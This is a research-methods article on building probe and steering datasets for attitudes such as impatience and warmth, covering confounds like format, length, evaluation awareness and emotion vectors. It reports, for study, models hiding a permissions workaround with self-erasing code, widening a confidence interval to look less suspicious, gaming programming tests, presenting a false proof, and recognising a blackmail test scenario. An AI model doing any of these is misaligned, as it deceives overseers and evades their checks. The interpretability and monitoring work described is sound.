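One probe learned from the usual contrast, benchmark tests against free-form requests. Another learned from all four sets, with both kinds of test on one side and both kinds of request on the other. The table shows how often each probe called a prompt a test, using activations from layer 24:

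| Prompts | Usual training | Crossed training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real requests in free form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on and almost completely wrong on the other two, so it was evidently detecting the benchmark format. The results were similar in the other layers Devbunova examined.

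The source of the requests can't explain this result, because the rewritten requests came from the same collection as the free-form ones, none of which the probe classified as tests. DeepSeek-V3's writing style is unlikely to explain it either, because Devbunova also had the model rewrite requests in an academic tone without a benchmark layout, and the probe classified almost none of those requests as tests.

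An error in the rewriting initially hid part of the effect. Some rewritten questions contained a filled-in answer, which real benchmark questions don't have. With those answers included, the usual probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%. An accidental difference like this can make a confound such as format look smaller than it is.

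The success of the crossed probe is much less certain. Both sets of real requests come from ShareGPT, and the tests come from other collections, so the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's topics instead of the purpose of a prompt. The examples used to check the probe came from the same four sets, so they can't show which it learned. The free-form tests are also a weak stand-in, as Devbunova acknowledges. The first line of a dialogue contains no test question, so little besides its source marks it as a test.

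Length may have helped the crossed probe too. Devbunova argues that matching lengths rules out length as a shortcut, but this holds only for the usual probe, because lengths were matched only for the original contrast. The free-form tests are shorter than the free-form requests, and the benchmark tests are slightly shorter than the rewritten requests. Crossing format with purpose therefore leaves tests shorter in both formats.

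Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This fits the worry about sources, since a probe that had learned what tests have in common might have flagged some. But these prompts imitate real harmful requests, so many people might not recognise them as tests either.

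The study also covers only one model, and reliance on format may vary with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with up to about 14 billion parameters whether prompts were tests and had a judge classify their stated reasons. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons in the smallest models and about 60% in the largest, which more often recognised a benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but the results are some evidence that larger models rely less on format.

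Crossing removes only the differences that builders cross. In the spreadsheet assistant example, the probe has another shortcut if one model writes the short impatient replies and another writes the rest, or if only users who ramble receive long replies. The safest arrangement is for the same model to write all four kinds of reply to the same scenarios. Builders also need to put all the replies to a scenario in the same set when they split the data into training and test sets.

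### Predicting the label from the surface

Builders can check for shortcuts before they record any activations. A *surface-only classifier* predicts each reply's label using only surface properties such as word count and punctuation. If it does clearly better than guessing, a probe could also be relying on those properties to predict the label.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran this check on a warmth dataset in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5 wrote the dataset's 1,000 families of five answers, which range from very cold to very warm. The answers in a family are supposed to give the same facts and advice, and to agree or disagree with the user to the same degree. Ogasawara and colleagues expected cold answers to be shorter, so they varied and constrained the lengths, but report that this only partly worked.

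Their classifiers had to sort answers into cold, neutral and warm, or into all five levels:

| What the classifier used | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common class | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| Word count alone | 48.3% | 23.6% |
| Seven surface features | 65.6% | 43.1% |
| The words themselves, weighted by how distinctive they are | 74.3% | 56.1% |

The seven features were counts of words, characters, sentences, punctuation and certain pronouns. With three classes, a classifier using only these features improved on guessing by about three-quarters as much as one using the words themselves. Word count contributed relatively little of this improvement, so matching lengths more strictly would probably leave many of the other cues in place. Some of those cues are not accidental, since pronouns such as "we" and "you" can help make an answer warm.

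Ogasawara and colleagues also compared the warmest and coldest answers, which they used to build their steering vector. The warmest answer was longer in 79.5% of families, by 7.7 words on average. This gap is consistent but fairly small. With the invented sizes from the first section, a 50-word gap reduced the cosine to 0.55, but a 7.7-word gap would reduce it only to 0.97. The real effect per word could be larger, especially if the answers are short.

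A classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how badly a confound distorts a difference-of-means vector, because the distortion depends on the size of the gap between the two averages. If every impatient reply has 30 words and every patient one has 31, word count predicts the label perfectly, but the one-word gap hardly changes the vector. In another dataset, lengths might vary so widely that word count predicts the label poorly despite a 25-word gap in the averages, which distorts the vector much more. Builders should report the accuracy as well as the average gap, because a trained probe can use a small, consistent cue that hardly affects the difference of means.

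For the impatience dataset, the features could include counts of words, sentences, commas, question marks, exclamation marks and list items. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50% accuracy. On 200 independent test replies, accuracy up to about 57% is consistent with guessing, so a smaller test set would miss moderate shortcuts.

### Audit and prune

If the classifier finds a shortcut in a finished dataset, builders can remove the pairs that contribute most to it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for this, called Audit-Prune, and applies it to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The newer version of TruthfulQA has 790 questions, each with a true and a false answer. Without the questions, a classifier using only six features of each answer, mostly concerning negation, hedging and length, told true answers from false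 ones with 68.9% accuracy (AUC 0.715).

Audit-Prune works as follows:

1. Fit the surface-only classifier to the current pairs.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the shortcut.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and repeat until the AUC falls to a chosen limit.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUC above the limit.

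The score for pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_{f} |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\{\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\}$$

where $\beta_f$ is the classifier's weight for feature $f$, $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the pair's two answers in standard deviations, and $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference over all pairs. The last factor is 1 if the pair follows the general trend for that feature and 0 if it doesn't.

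Suppose that impatient replies are generally shorter and have fewer exclamation marks, that length has a weight of 0.8, and that its standard deviation is 20 words. A pair whose impatient reply is 30 words shorter, or 1.5 standard deviations, gets $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$ for length. If that reply also has more exclamation marks than its partner, the exclamation marks add nothing to the score because they go against the trend. A pair whose impatient reply is longer and has more exclamation marks scores 0, so it is among the last removed.

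Namjoo and colleagues set an AUC limit of 0.53 and kept 476 of the 790 pairs, which lowered the AUC to 0.528. They needed to refit after each removal to reach this limit. When they scored the pairs only once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58.

To test whether the pruning helped, they wrote 131 new pairs with reversed cues, so that the false answers had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. They trained classifiers on representations from nine language models, using either the full dataset or the pruned one. The classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of the reversed pairs after training on the full dataset, and on 45.0% after training on the pruned one. That is still worse than guessing, so pruning weakened this classifier's shortcut without eliminating it. Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs,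 but none changed significantly on 131 naturally written pairs.

A low AUC after pruning shows only that these six features no longer predict the label. Namjoo and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee that the dataset is free of shortcuts. They also warn that a cue may be a natural part of the subject matter. TruthfulQA is about misconceptions, so a true answer often has to begin with a denial, and removing such answers makes the test less representative.

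Pruning also discards much of the data when most pairs differ in length in the same direction. In the warmth dataset, the warmest answer is longer in about 795 of 1,000 families, so keeping equal numbers in each direction would leave only about 410. Builders who can still generate text would do better to rewrite the pairs whose lengths differ too much.

Checking for shortcuts early matters because other researchers may reuse a dataset without removing them. In HaluEval, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones average 2.3, and the six features predict the labels with an AUC of 0.973. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, and the features predict the labels of those examples almost as well.

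### When shortness is part of impatience

All these methods treat length as separate from the attitude, but impatient people often write short answers *because* they are impatient. Length is then a *mediator*, a means by which the attitude affects the reply. Forcing lengths to be equal can therefore remove part of what researchers want to study, a problem statisticians call *over-control*.

Matching by bins has this effect if the most impatient replies are also the shortest. As an illustration, suppose that the strength of impatience in the impatient replies averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Full impatience shortens a reply by 40 words, and unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 15 words. Patient replies then average 60 words and impatient ones 40. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed and researchers choose impatient replies to fit the lengths of the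 patient ones, the expected strength falls to

$$0.5 - \frac{40 \times 0.25^2}{40^2 \times 0.25^2 + 15^2} \times 20 \approx 0.35$$

The fraction is how much the expected strength of the impatience drops with each extra word. The chosen replies are 20 words longer than impatient replies usually are, so matching has removed the length gap by selecting replies that are less impatient.

Crossing avoids this selection because the builders ask for each length directly. But it can change the attitude in other ways. An impatient assistant may fill 60 words by lecturing the user, which adds contempt. A patient assistant limited to seven words may seem curt. A judge should therefore score all four kinds of reply, and the impatient ones should score about equally at both lengths.

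Assigned roles raise a similar problem because they can lead a model to elaborate more. Ji and colleagues report that roles improved expert depth and procedural completeness, and that these gains remained when they controlled for length. Reporting results with and without such a control lets readers see how much of an effect depends on length.

The specification for impatience lists brevity among the neighbouring traits that don't count as impatience. In a dataset that follows it, matching reply lengths therefore removes a common consequence of impatience, but nothing the specification counts as a sign of it. Someone who wants to detect impatient replies in ordinary use might reasonably disagree and keep length as evidence. Their probe could work well, but they couldn't claim that it measures impatience separately from brevity.

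### Choosing between matching and crossing

Matching is better when plenty of texts already exist and the attitude doesn't cause the difference in length. For example, the length of the stories about impatient characters mostly reflects how much scene-setting the writer included, so discarding the longest stories should do little harm. Crossing is better when builders can write new replies and expect people to use the probe on both short and long ones.

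When the attitude itself probably affects length, as with impatience, builders should report results from replies of natural length as well as from a crossed set. In the crossed set, subtracting the long replies from the short ones within each attitude also gives a length direction, which builders can use to estimate how much of the natural-length vector comes from length. Builders without a crossed set could get a length direction from existing pairs. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* describes 994 pairs of concise and verbose answers with the same meaning.

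Comparing the vectors on new replies can then show which is more useful. Suppose the natural-length vector predicts human ratings of impatience better than the crossed one across ordinary replies. If it still does among replies of nearly equal length, the crossed replies were probably missing part of the attitude. If the advantage disappears, the natural-length vector was only better at detecting short replies.

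## When a scenario measures the situation or someone else's feelings

Even if the impatient and patient replies match in length and format and no single word gives the label away, their scenarios may still differ. If every impatient reply answers an inattentive user and every patient reply answers an attentive one, the difference of means could represent the user's inattention, the user's feelings, or another attitude that the scenario evokes, such as concern, instead of the assistant's impatience. A classifier that uses only surface features can't detect these errors, because they come from what the texts mean.

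### Peiris's objection to emotion vectors

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety tests) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic applied the emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues to episodes in which this model misbehaved. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the results are consistent with two accounts. In one, the model has internal states that work like emotions and drive its behaviour. In the other, the model represents situations, and the emotion vectors capture only the part of a situation that people would describe in emotional terms. The argument has five steps:

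1. The vectors come from stories about emotions that researchers chose in advance, and each story also describes a situation. A desperate character, for example, usually has few options left.
2. People describe situations in emotional language, so emotions and situations go together in the text that models learn from.
3. The extraction method recovers anything that goes with the emotion label, so it can't separate the emotion from the situation.
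4. The model may organise situations by features of its own, such as how constrained it is, how likely it is that someone is watching, how many actions remain open and whether the consequences can be undone.
5. If these features drive behaviour, steering with an emotion vector works only as far as the vector overlaps with them, and an emotion probe misses any feature that doesn't overlap.

The third step follows from the same arithmetic that lets reply length into the difference of means. Suppose that $a$ is the vector for desperation, $c$ is the vector for having few options, and $s$ measures how few options a character has, from 0 to 1. If $s$ averages 0.8 in the desperate stories and 0.2 in the others, the difference of means is

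$$d = a + 0.6\,c$$

If the model has no separate representation of desperation, $a$ is zero and the result is $0.6\,c$. This still separates desperate stories from the rest, responds to new stories about trapped people, and may change the model's behaviour when researchers add it. None of these results shows that $a$ is nonzero. The fourth step is the uncertain one, and Peiris supports it with evidence from the system card and the original study.

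### The evidence for situations

To study destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked to, Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and had the model continue. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering with "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic suggests that negative emotion vectors push the model to stop and think, much as people ruminate when they feel bad. Peiris replies that paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a trait, so their common effect is easier to explain if both put the model in a careful, risk-aware context. But a common effect doesn't require a common representation, since people also double-check their work for different reasons, such as worry or conscientiousness.

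In another episode, the model tried to prove an algebraic inequality that couldn't be proved. The "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case, and spiked when it briefly doubted this approach. At the end, "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers the positive emotion anomalous, since the model had achieved nothing, and argues that the vectors followed changes in the situation, from having no path to having one. But a person who wrongly believes a proof is finished would also be satisfied. Whether the vectors track the situation or emotion, they would be expected to follow the model's view of its progress, so this episode doesn't favour either account.

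The remaining evidence comes from steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 on programming tasks that it could pass only by a trick. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it used such tricks about 5% of the time when steered strongly against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. Yet in one of their examples, the text from the model steered towards "desperate" shows no clear sign of desperation. Steering against "calm" also increased the tricks, but with visible agitation, including "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Peiris argues that if desperation were the cause, amplifying it should make the model sound desperate. This is a reasonable objection to calling the vector "desperate", though people can act out of desperation while sounding composed. Peiris later describes the same experiment as changing the model's tone but not its behaviour, which is the reverse of what Sofroniew and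 colleagues found.

For an attitude dataset, the most important result is that the text didn't express the emotion the vector represents. A judge would have scored the composed transcript near zero for desperation. This mismatch can also occur without steering. In transcripts from the model's training, the "frustrated" vector became active when a program the model was operating didn't respond as expected, but the model only wrote that a list showed "1", "2", "3" without periods. Such a probe may detect obstacles whether or not the assistant expresses frustration with them.

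### Where the two accounts disagree

Sofroniew and colleagues interpret each vector as the broad concept of an emotion. They think it responds to an expressed emotion, to a character known to feel the emotion and to a situation likely to provoke it. In one of their tests, a user writes "I feel really great right now" and reports having taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector is more active for the dangerous 8,000 mg dose, even though the user is cheerful in both versions. They attribute this to the model's assessment of the situation, not the user's expressed state.

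The disagreement is over whether the vectors represent anything besides the situation. The best evidence that they do comes from 16 short texts of the form "Person A is calm but Person B is nervous", each followed by a statement that mentions both people again. When the text returned to the calm person, the "calm" vector rose in the later layers while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. These texts state an emotion without describing the events behind it, so a representation of narrowing options or likely monitoring wouldn't explain the result. But the emotion words appear earlier in each text, and the model may be retrieving the meaning of a word. The result supports the view that the model has a concept of calmness it can attach to a person, but it doesn't show that the same concept drives behaviour.

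| Observation | If the vectors represent emotion concepts | If they are projections of situations |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors respond to texts that don't name the emotion | Expected | Expected |
| Vectors vary mainly in pleasantness and intensity | Expected | Expected |
| Steering changes behaviour | Expected | Expected where emotion and situation overlap |
| A person's stated emotion returns when the text mentions them again | Expected | Hard to explain without a described situation |
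| Emotion readings while a model conceals a violation | Should show a recognisable pattern | Should be flat while other features are active |

The last row is the comparison Peiris proposes. In one concealment episode, Mythos Preview worked around its permissions with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. According to Peiris, the system card analyses these episodes with *sparse autoencoder features* and does not report emotion vectors for them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features without being given a list of emotions. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active in these episodes. If the emotion vectors showed no change at the same moments, they would be missing the relevant information because it lies outside the directions they cover.

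The permissions episode could allow a comparison within one transcript. A tool that describes activations in words produced "escalating excitement" while the model built the workaround and purely strategic language while the model hid it. Peiris expects emotion readings to persist through both phases under the emotion account and to go flat during the concealment under the situation account. The first prediction is questionable because Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors track whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting state. A flat reading would also fit a model that has emotion-like states but is calm while concealing. The comparison would therefore show whether emotion probes can catch concealment, which is important for monitoring, but it might not settle what the vectors represent.

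Peiris also suggests measuring how closely the concealment features align with the emotion vectors. Anthropic did this for one feature, "unsafe and risky code". The ten closest emotion vectors were all for unpleasant, intense emotions, which appears to support an emotional component. But the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", had cosines of only 0.13 with the feature, so any one of them accounts for less than 2% of its squared length ($0.13^2 \approx 0.017$), though several emotion vectors together could account for more. Third, Peiris proposes checking whether features for cheating become active before or after "desperate" rises. If the cheating features become active first or at the same time, Peiris would treat desperation as a correlate of the situation, not the cause of the cheating.

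Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, compares Claude's emotion representations with what emotions do in animals and people. The representations influence what the model writes, but Goldenberg finds no sign of the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that define emotion in biological systems. This objection concerns the term "functional emotions" and would stand even if the representations tracked emotion concepts perfectly.

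*World Properties without World Models* (2026) offers word associations as a simpler explanation for part of the evidence. It uses stories written under a ban on naming the emotion, and represents each story by the average of its words' static embeddings. These averages identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41–51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8.3% for guessing. The original stories weren't available, so the result tests the procedure, not Claude itself. Successful decoding from such stories therefore isn't evidence for either account, since word associations can also produce it. Tests that change only a dose are harder to explain by word associations.

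Builders of an impatience dataset can test whether their direction responds to impatient replies or to provoking users by varying the two separately. They can do this without deciding between general theories of emotion vectors.

### Whose attitude the activations represent

A message from a grieving user may activate a sadness vector because the user is sad, because the assistant is about to write a sad reply, or both. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts to separate these possibilities. In one, only the user is bored. The user complains about having to write "yet another boring report", and Claude's reply begins, "I think boring reports are still worth doing well!"

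Researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion readings at the end of the user's message with those at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, and found a correlation of only 0.11. Readings at the colon also predicted the readings during the reply much better than readings at the end of the user's message did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.59. This suggests that the readings at the colon mostly reflect the coming reply. But the researchers used only eight prompts, which they chose because the user's state and the expected reply differ. The first correlation would presumably be higher for prompts where an assistant would naturally share the user's mood, such as good news.

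How well a position separates the assistant's emotion from the user's also depends on the model. A replication on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct found mostly similar results, but its readings at the assistant's position correlated with the user's emotion at 0.63. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation the two positions have in common, about 40% in Llama and 1% in Claude. Llama may still represent the user's feelings when it starts its reply, or its replies may echo the user's mood, in which case the reading correctly reflects the assistant's expressed attitude. Having a judge score the replies would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, builders can't assume that a position that separates the speakers in one model will do so in another.

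Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for separate representations of the two speakers' emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant. Because the two emotions varied independently, the researchers could compute separate vectors for each speaker's emotion during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns, four sets in all.

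The vectors for the assistant's emotion during its own turns were nearly the same as those for the human's emotion during the human's turns. These are *present-speaker* vectors. The vectors for the emotion of whoever wasn't speaking also resembled each other, but they were nearly perpendicular to the present-speaker vectors. Replacing the roles with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave similar results. The original story vectors resemble the present-speaker vectors more than the other set, so they aren't specific to the assistant. Anthropic also warns in the system card that the probes apply to any character, including the user.

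For an impatience dataset, this means that the choice of tokens determines whose attitude the direction represents. Let $p$ be the vector for the present speaker's impatience and $o$ the vector for the other speaker's impatience, with equal lengths and at right angles. As an illustration, suppose that 40% of the tokens in each conversation are the assistant's and 60% are the user's. The negative examples have two patient speakers. The results depend on who is impatient in the positive examples:

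| Who is impatient | Average over the whole conversation | Cosine with $p$ | Average over the assistant's replies | Cosine with $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant | $0.4p + 0.6o$ | 0.55 | $p$ | 1.00 |
| Only the user | $0.6p + 0.4o$ | 0.83 | $o$ | 0.00 |
| Both | $p + o$ | 0.71 | $p + o$ | 0.71 |

If researchers average over the whole conversation, impatient users give a better present-speaker vector than an impatient assistant does, because the users write more of the text. That vector would also respond to an impatient assistant later, so a quick test might not reveal that the assistant was patient in every training example. Averaging over only the assistant's replies fixes this, except when both speakers are impatient. Builders also need to keep the user's attitude the same on both sides of the contrast, or vary it independently of the assistant's.

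Another approach is to remove the user's attitude by subtraction. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, define two vectors for each trait in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The model-persona vector comes from prompts that instruct the model to show the trait, and the user-persona vector comes from prompts in which the model responds to a user who shows it. Their "I-Thou" vector is the difference:

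$$v_{\text{IT}} = v_{\text{MP}} - v_{\text{UP}}$$

Suppose that both vectors contain a common part $t$, the general idea of impatience, plus a part specific to who is impatient: $m$ for the model and $u$ for the user. Then $v_{\text{MP}} = t + m$ and $v_{\text{UP}} = t + u$. Subtracting $v_{\text{UP}}$ from $v_{\text{MP}}$ removes $t$ and leaves $m - u$, so the user's impatience now lowers the score. If $m$, $u$ and $t$ are perpendicular and $m$ and $u$ have the same length, a conversation in which both speakers are equally impatient scores zero, the same as one in which neither is.

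The user-persona vector may also contain the model's planned reaction to the user, such as an apology. Subtracting it would then lower the scores of apologetic replies for reasons unrelated to the model's attitude. Zhong and Li use the I-Thou vector only to set the size of other steering vectors, so their experiments don't show whether the subtraction isolates the model's attitude. For impatience, keeping the user constant is simpler and has neither side effect.

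### When the assistant responds with care

A scenario can evoke the wrong attitude even in the right holder. Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 test prompts covering emotions as different as anger, calm and surprise, but all of them activated the "loving" vector at the colon just before the reply. The researchers consider this consistent with a tendency to reply with empathy. Six of the prompts mention a loved one, such as a daughter, a spouse or a dog that has died, and affection for them could explain part of the effect. The other six mention no loved one and include an eviction, a job interview and a quiet afternoon with tea. "Loving" also rose from the user's message to that colon in all eight prompts that separate the speakers, even when the user called the assistant's last response a waste of time.

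An assistant's first reaction to a difficult user may therefore be care instead of impatience. Suppose that a provoking scenario adds 0.3 of impatience to the activations and 0.6 of care, compared with an ordinary request, and that the two directions are perpendicular. The cosine between the difference of means and impatience is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.45$$

Most of this vector represents care. Comparing two scenarios that evoke equal care would remove that part. For the spreadsheet assistant, the user whose messages failed to load is a useful comparison because that user also needs help for the third time. Comparing with a user who asks for the first time would leave more of the care in the vector.

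Another case in the same study shows how a frustrating user can cause concern. The user asked for help in a jumble of technical terms, complaining that an algorithm returned "blue values". The "afraid" vector became active as the model considered whether the user might be confused or unwell, and the "loving" vector then became active when the model planned a patient and helpful answer. A user who asks the same question about undoing a change for the third time, without explanation, could evoke a similar response because they might have a memory problem. Adding "Sorry, was on my phone" to the user's message makes this interpretation less likely.

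Replies that mention an attitude without expressing it can also mislead a probe. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview 450 questions about its circumstances and compared probe readings with a judge's scores for expressed emotion. The correlations were modest, from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for how positive or negative the emotion was. When the probes detected negative emotion that the judge did not, the reply usually described an emotion without showing it. One such reply described "something that functions like resistance" and added that it was not exactly distress. The judge gave it 1.2 out of 10, while the probe reading for concepts related to depression was two standard deviations above average.

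An impatience dataset needs negative examples that mention impatience without expressing it, such as "You're not wasting my time, and I don't mind repeating this." A judge should give this reply 0 on the impatience rubric. If the probe scores it as high as an impatient reply like "as I've now told you twice", the probe is responding to impatience as a topic. Builders should also score all replies for care, concern and amusement. If the scenarios raise care scores by 40 points and impatience scores by only 10, they are better suited to a care dataset.

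### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can also change the attitude a model expresses. A model may notice that a scenario is artificial from its format, or from clues such as an unlikely run of events, a user whose only purpose is to provoke, or an overly convenient temptation. It may then express the attitude that a test would reward.

Sofroniew and colleagues had this problem with a scenario in which an assistant learns that the executive about to restrict it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone there because it so readily recognised the scenario as a test, so they studied an earlier version. The final version's good record is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in a situation it believed was real, and the earlier version's results may not apply to the final one.

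In an impatience dataset, a model that recognises a scenario as a test would probably respond more patiently. Suppose that provoking users would normally raise the impatience score by 30 points, but the model recognises 60% of the scenarios as tests and answers those with perfect patience. The average rise is then 12 points. A builder might conclude that the scenarios aren't provoking enough and make them more extreme, which could make them easier to recognise as tests.

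If only the provoking conversations seem staged, the direction found from the difference of means will also include whatever the model computes when it recognises a test. Length matching and crossed formats won't remove this, because the plot itself makes the conversations seem staged. The neutral conversations should therefore be equally plausible. Before recording activations, builders can ask people who don't know the labels to rate how natural each conversation seems, then compare the average ratings for the two sides. They can also check whether the direction responds to mild impatience in ordinary conversations, which don't look like tests.

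### Varying the user and the reply separately

To separate impatience from the situation that provokes it, builders need patient replies to provoking users and impatient replies to ordinary ones. The scores below illustrate what three possible directions would give for four kinds of conversation:

| User | Assistant's reply | Direction for impatience | Direction for a provoking user | Equal mixture |
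|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored two answers and asks again | "Ctrl+Z, as I've now told you twice." | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ignored two answers and asks again | "Ctrl+Z, which works for most changes too." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks for the first time | "Ctrl+Z, and please be quicker next time." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks for the first time | "Ctrl+Z, which works for most changes too." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A dataset that pairs provoking users with impatient replies and ordinary users with patient ones contains only the top and bottom rows. All three directions separate those rows, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show which direction has been found. Testing that requires the two middle rows. If the plain reply to the inattentive user scores as high as the impatient one, the direction represents the situation.

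Let $a$ be what an impatient reply adds to the activations, $c$ what a provoking user adds, and $k$ anything extra that appears only when an impatient reply answers a provoking user. The comparisons then give:

$$\text{top row} - \text{bottom row} = a + c + k$$

$$\text{top row} - \text{second row} = a + k$$

$$\text{third row} - \text{bottom row} = a$$

Comparing patient and impatient replies to the same provoking user removes $c$ completely, because both replies follow the same conversation. But an impatient reply also departs from the assistant's usual manner and may be colder, so $a$ and $k$ can include those differences. The patient reply can also distort the comparison. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation of characters who stay outwardly calm when they might be expected to express anger. If a patient reply to a provoking user activates something similar, subtracting it adds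 the opposite of self-restraint to the vector. The plain reply to a first question doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to collect both kinds of baseline.

The same-user comparison also works only on the tokens of the reply. Before the reply begins, the two conversations are identical, so the difference between their activations is zero. To study activations before the reply, builders would have to compare prompts that often lead to impatient replies with prompts that rarely do. But those prompts describe different situations, which would reintroduce $c$.

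Builders can check that the direction isn't specific to one situation by repeating the same-user comparison in unrelated situations, with a different task for each of the four causes of impatience (repetition, rambling, indecision and late replies). If the four differences point in similar directions, no single cause can explain the result. Each situation still needs the comparison, because an average of the impatient replies alone would also include everything the assistant's replies have in common.

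In all four situations, the user is still slow in some way. The assistant might represent "this person is holding things up" more strongly when it writes an impatient reply than when it writes a patient one. The impatient reply to a first question tests for this, because that user hasn't delayed anything. But such a reply is hard to make natural. "Please be quicker next time" sounds hostile after a single polite question, so the reply's vector may contain more rudeness than impatience.

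| Comparison | What it isolates | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient and patient replies to the same provoking user | The effect of the reply, with the situation fixed | That the direction works in other situations, or that it excludes coldness |
| The same differences across unrelated situations | What the impatient replies have in common | That it is impatience and not reproach or obstruction by the user |
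| Plain replies to provoking and ordinary users | The effect of the situation, with the reply fixed | Whether the model is holding back an impatient reply |
| Plain replies to impatient and calm users | The effect of the user's attitude | How the assistant's own impatience is represented |

The last comparison tests whether the probe measures the assistant's attitude or the user's. An impatient user could write, "Come on, I haven't got all day. How do I undo this?" and a calm one, "I've got plenty of time today. How do I undo this?" The assistant gives the same plain answer to both. If its reply scores much higher after the first message, the probe is partly measuring the user's impatience.

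Builders can sample the replies from the model or write them. If 5% of a model's replies to a scenario are impatient, 400 samples will give about 20 impatient replies, along with many patient replies to the same user. When sampling takes too long, builders can write the replies and place them in the assistant's turn. The activations then show how the model processes impatient text attributed to the assistant, which may differ from what it computes when it produces such text. With even 20 sampled impatient replies, builders can check whether a direction derived from the written replies also separates the model's own impatient replies from its patient ones.

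This method can't completely rule out Peiris's objection, because someone could describe an impatient reply as a new situation in which the assistant has just snapped at the user. But under that version of the objection, patient and impatient replies to the same user need not score alike. If the builders define the situation as everything before the reply, the two accounts make different predictions about the middle rows of the four-conversation table, and a few hundred conversations are enough to compare them.

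## Testing whether the internal direction tracks the attitude

Comparing patient and impatient replies to the same user deals with only one of many rival explanations, so builders also need to test the direction on material that wasn't used to make it. The weakest tests show only that the pairs in the dataset have something in common, while the strongest show that the direction responds more to impatience than to anything similar, and that adding it changes what the model writes.

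### Agreement among the pairs

Each impatient reply and its patient counterpart give a difference, $\Delta_i = h(x_i^{+}) - h(x_i^{-})$. The difference of means $d$ is the average of these, and few individual pairs may resemble it. Braun measures the resemblance with the mean cosine between the individual differences and $d$:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\Delta_i\cdot d}{|\Delta_i|\,|d|}$$

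Suppose each difference is the sum of a part of size 1 that all pairs share and a perpendicular part of size 2 that is unique to that pair. With many pairs, $A$ is then $1/\sqrt{1^2+2^2} \approx 0.45$. Unrelated differences of equal size give about $1/\sqrt{n}$ rather than zero, because each one contributes to $d$. This is 0.10 for 100 pairs and 0.32 for ten. How the replies are paired affects $A$ but not $d$. Pairing a reply about spreadsheets with one about train tickets would add a difference in topic and lower $A$.

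For each of 36 behaviours in the smaller Llama 2 chat model, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs and steered with it on 500 other questions. When the differences within pairs pointed in more similar directions, steering had larger effects overall and had the opposite effect on fewer questions. Most of these differences lay close to the vector for the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, but they were scattered for the six hardest, and some were perpendicular to it. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative examples overlapped less along $d$. Dataset builders can check both the agreement between pairs and this overlap before steering.

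Low agreement could mean that the model has no single direction for impatience, or that the dataset mixes several. If the pairs about repetition agree with one another and the pairs about lateness do too, but the two groups don't match, the builders have two directions and should test them separately. High agreement can come from something other than impatience. If every impatient reply begins with "As I said", the pairs will agree because of that phrase.

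### How many bad examples a direction tolerates

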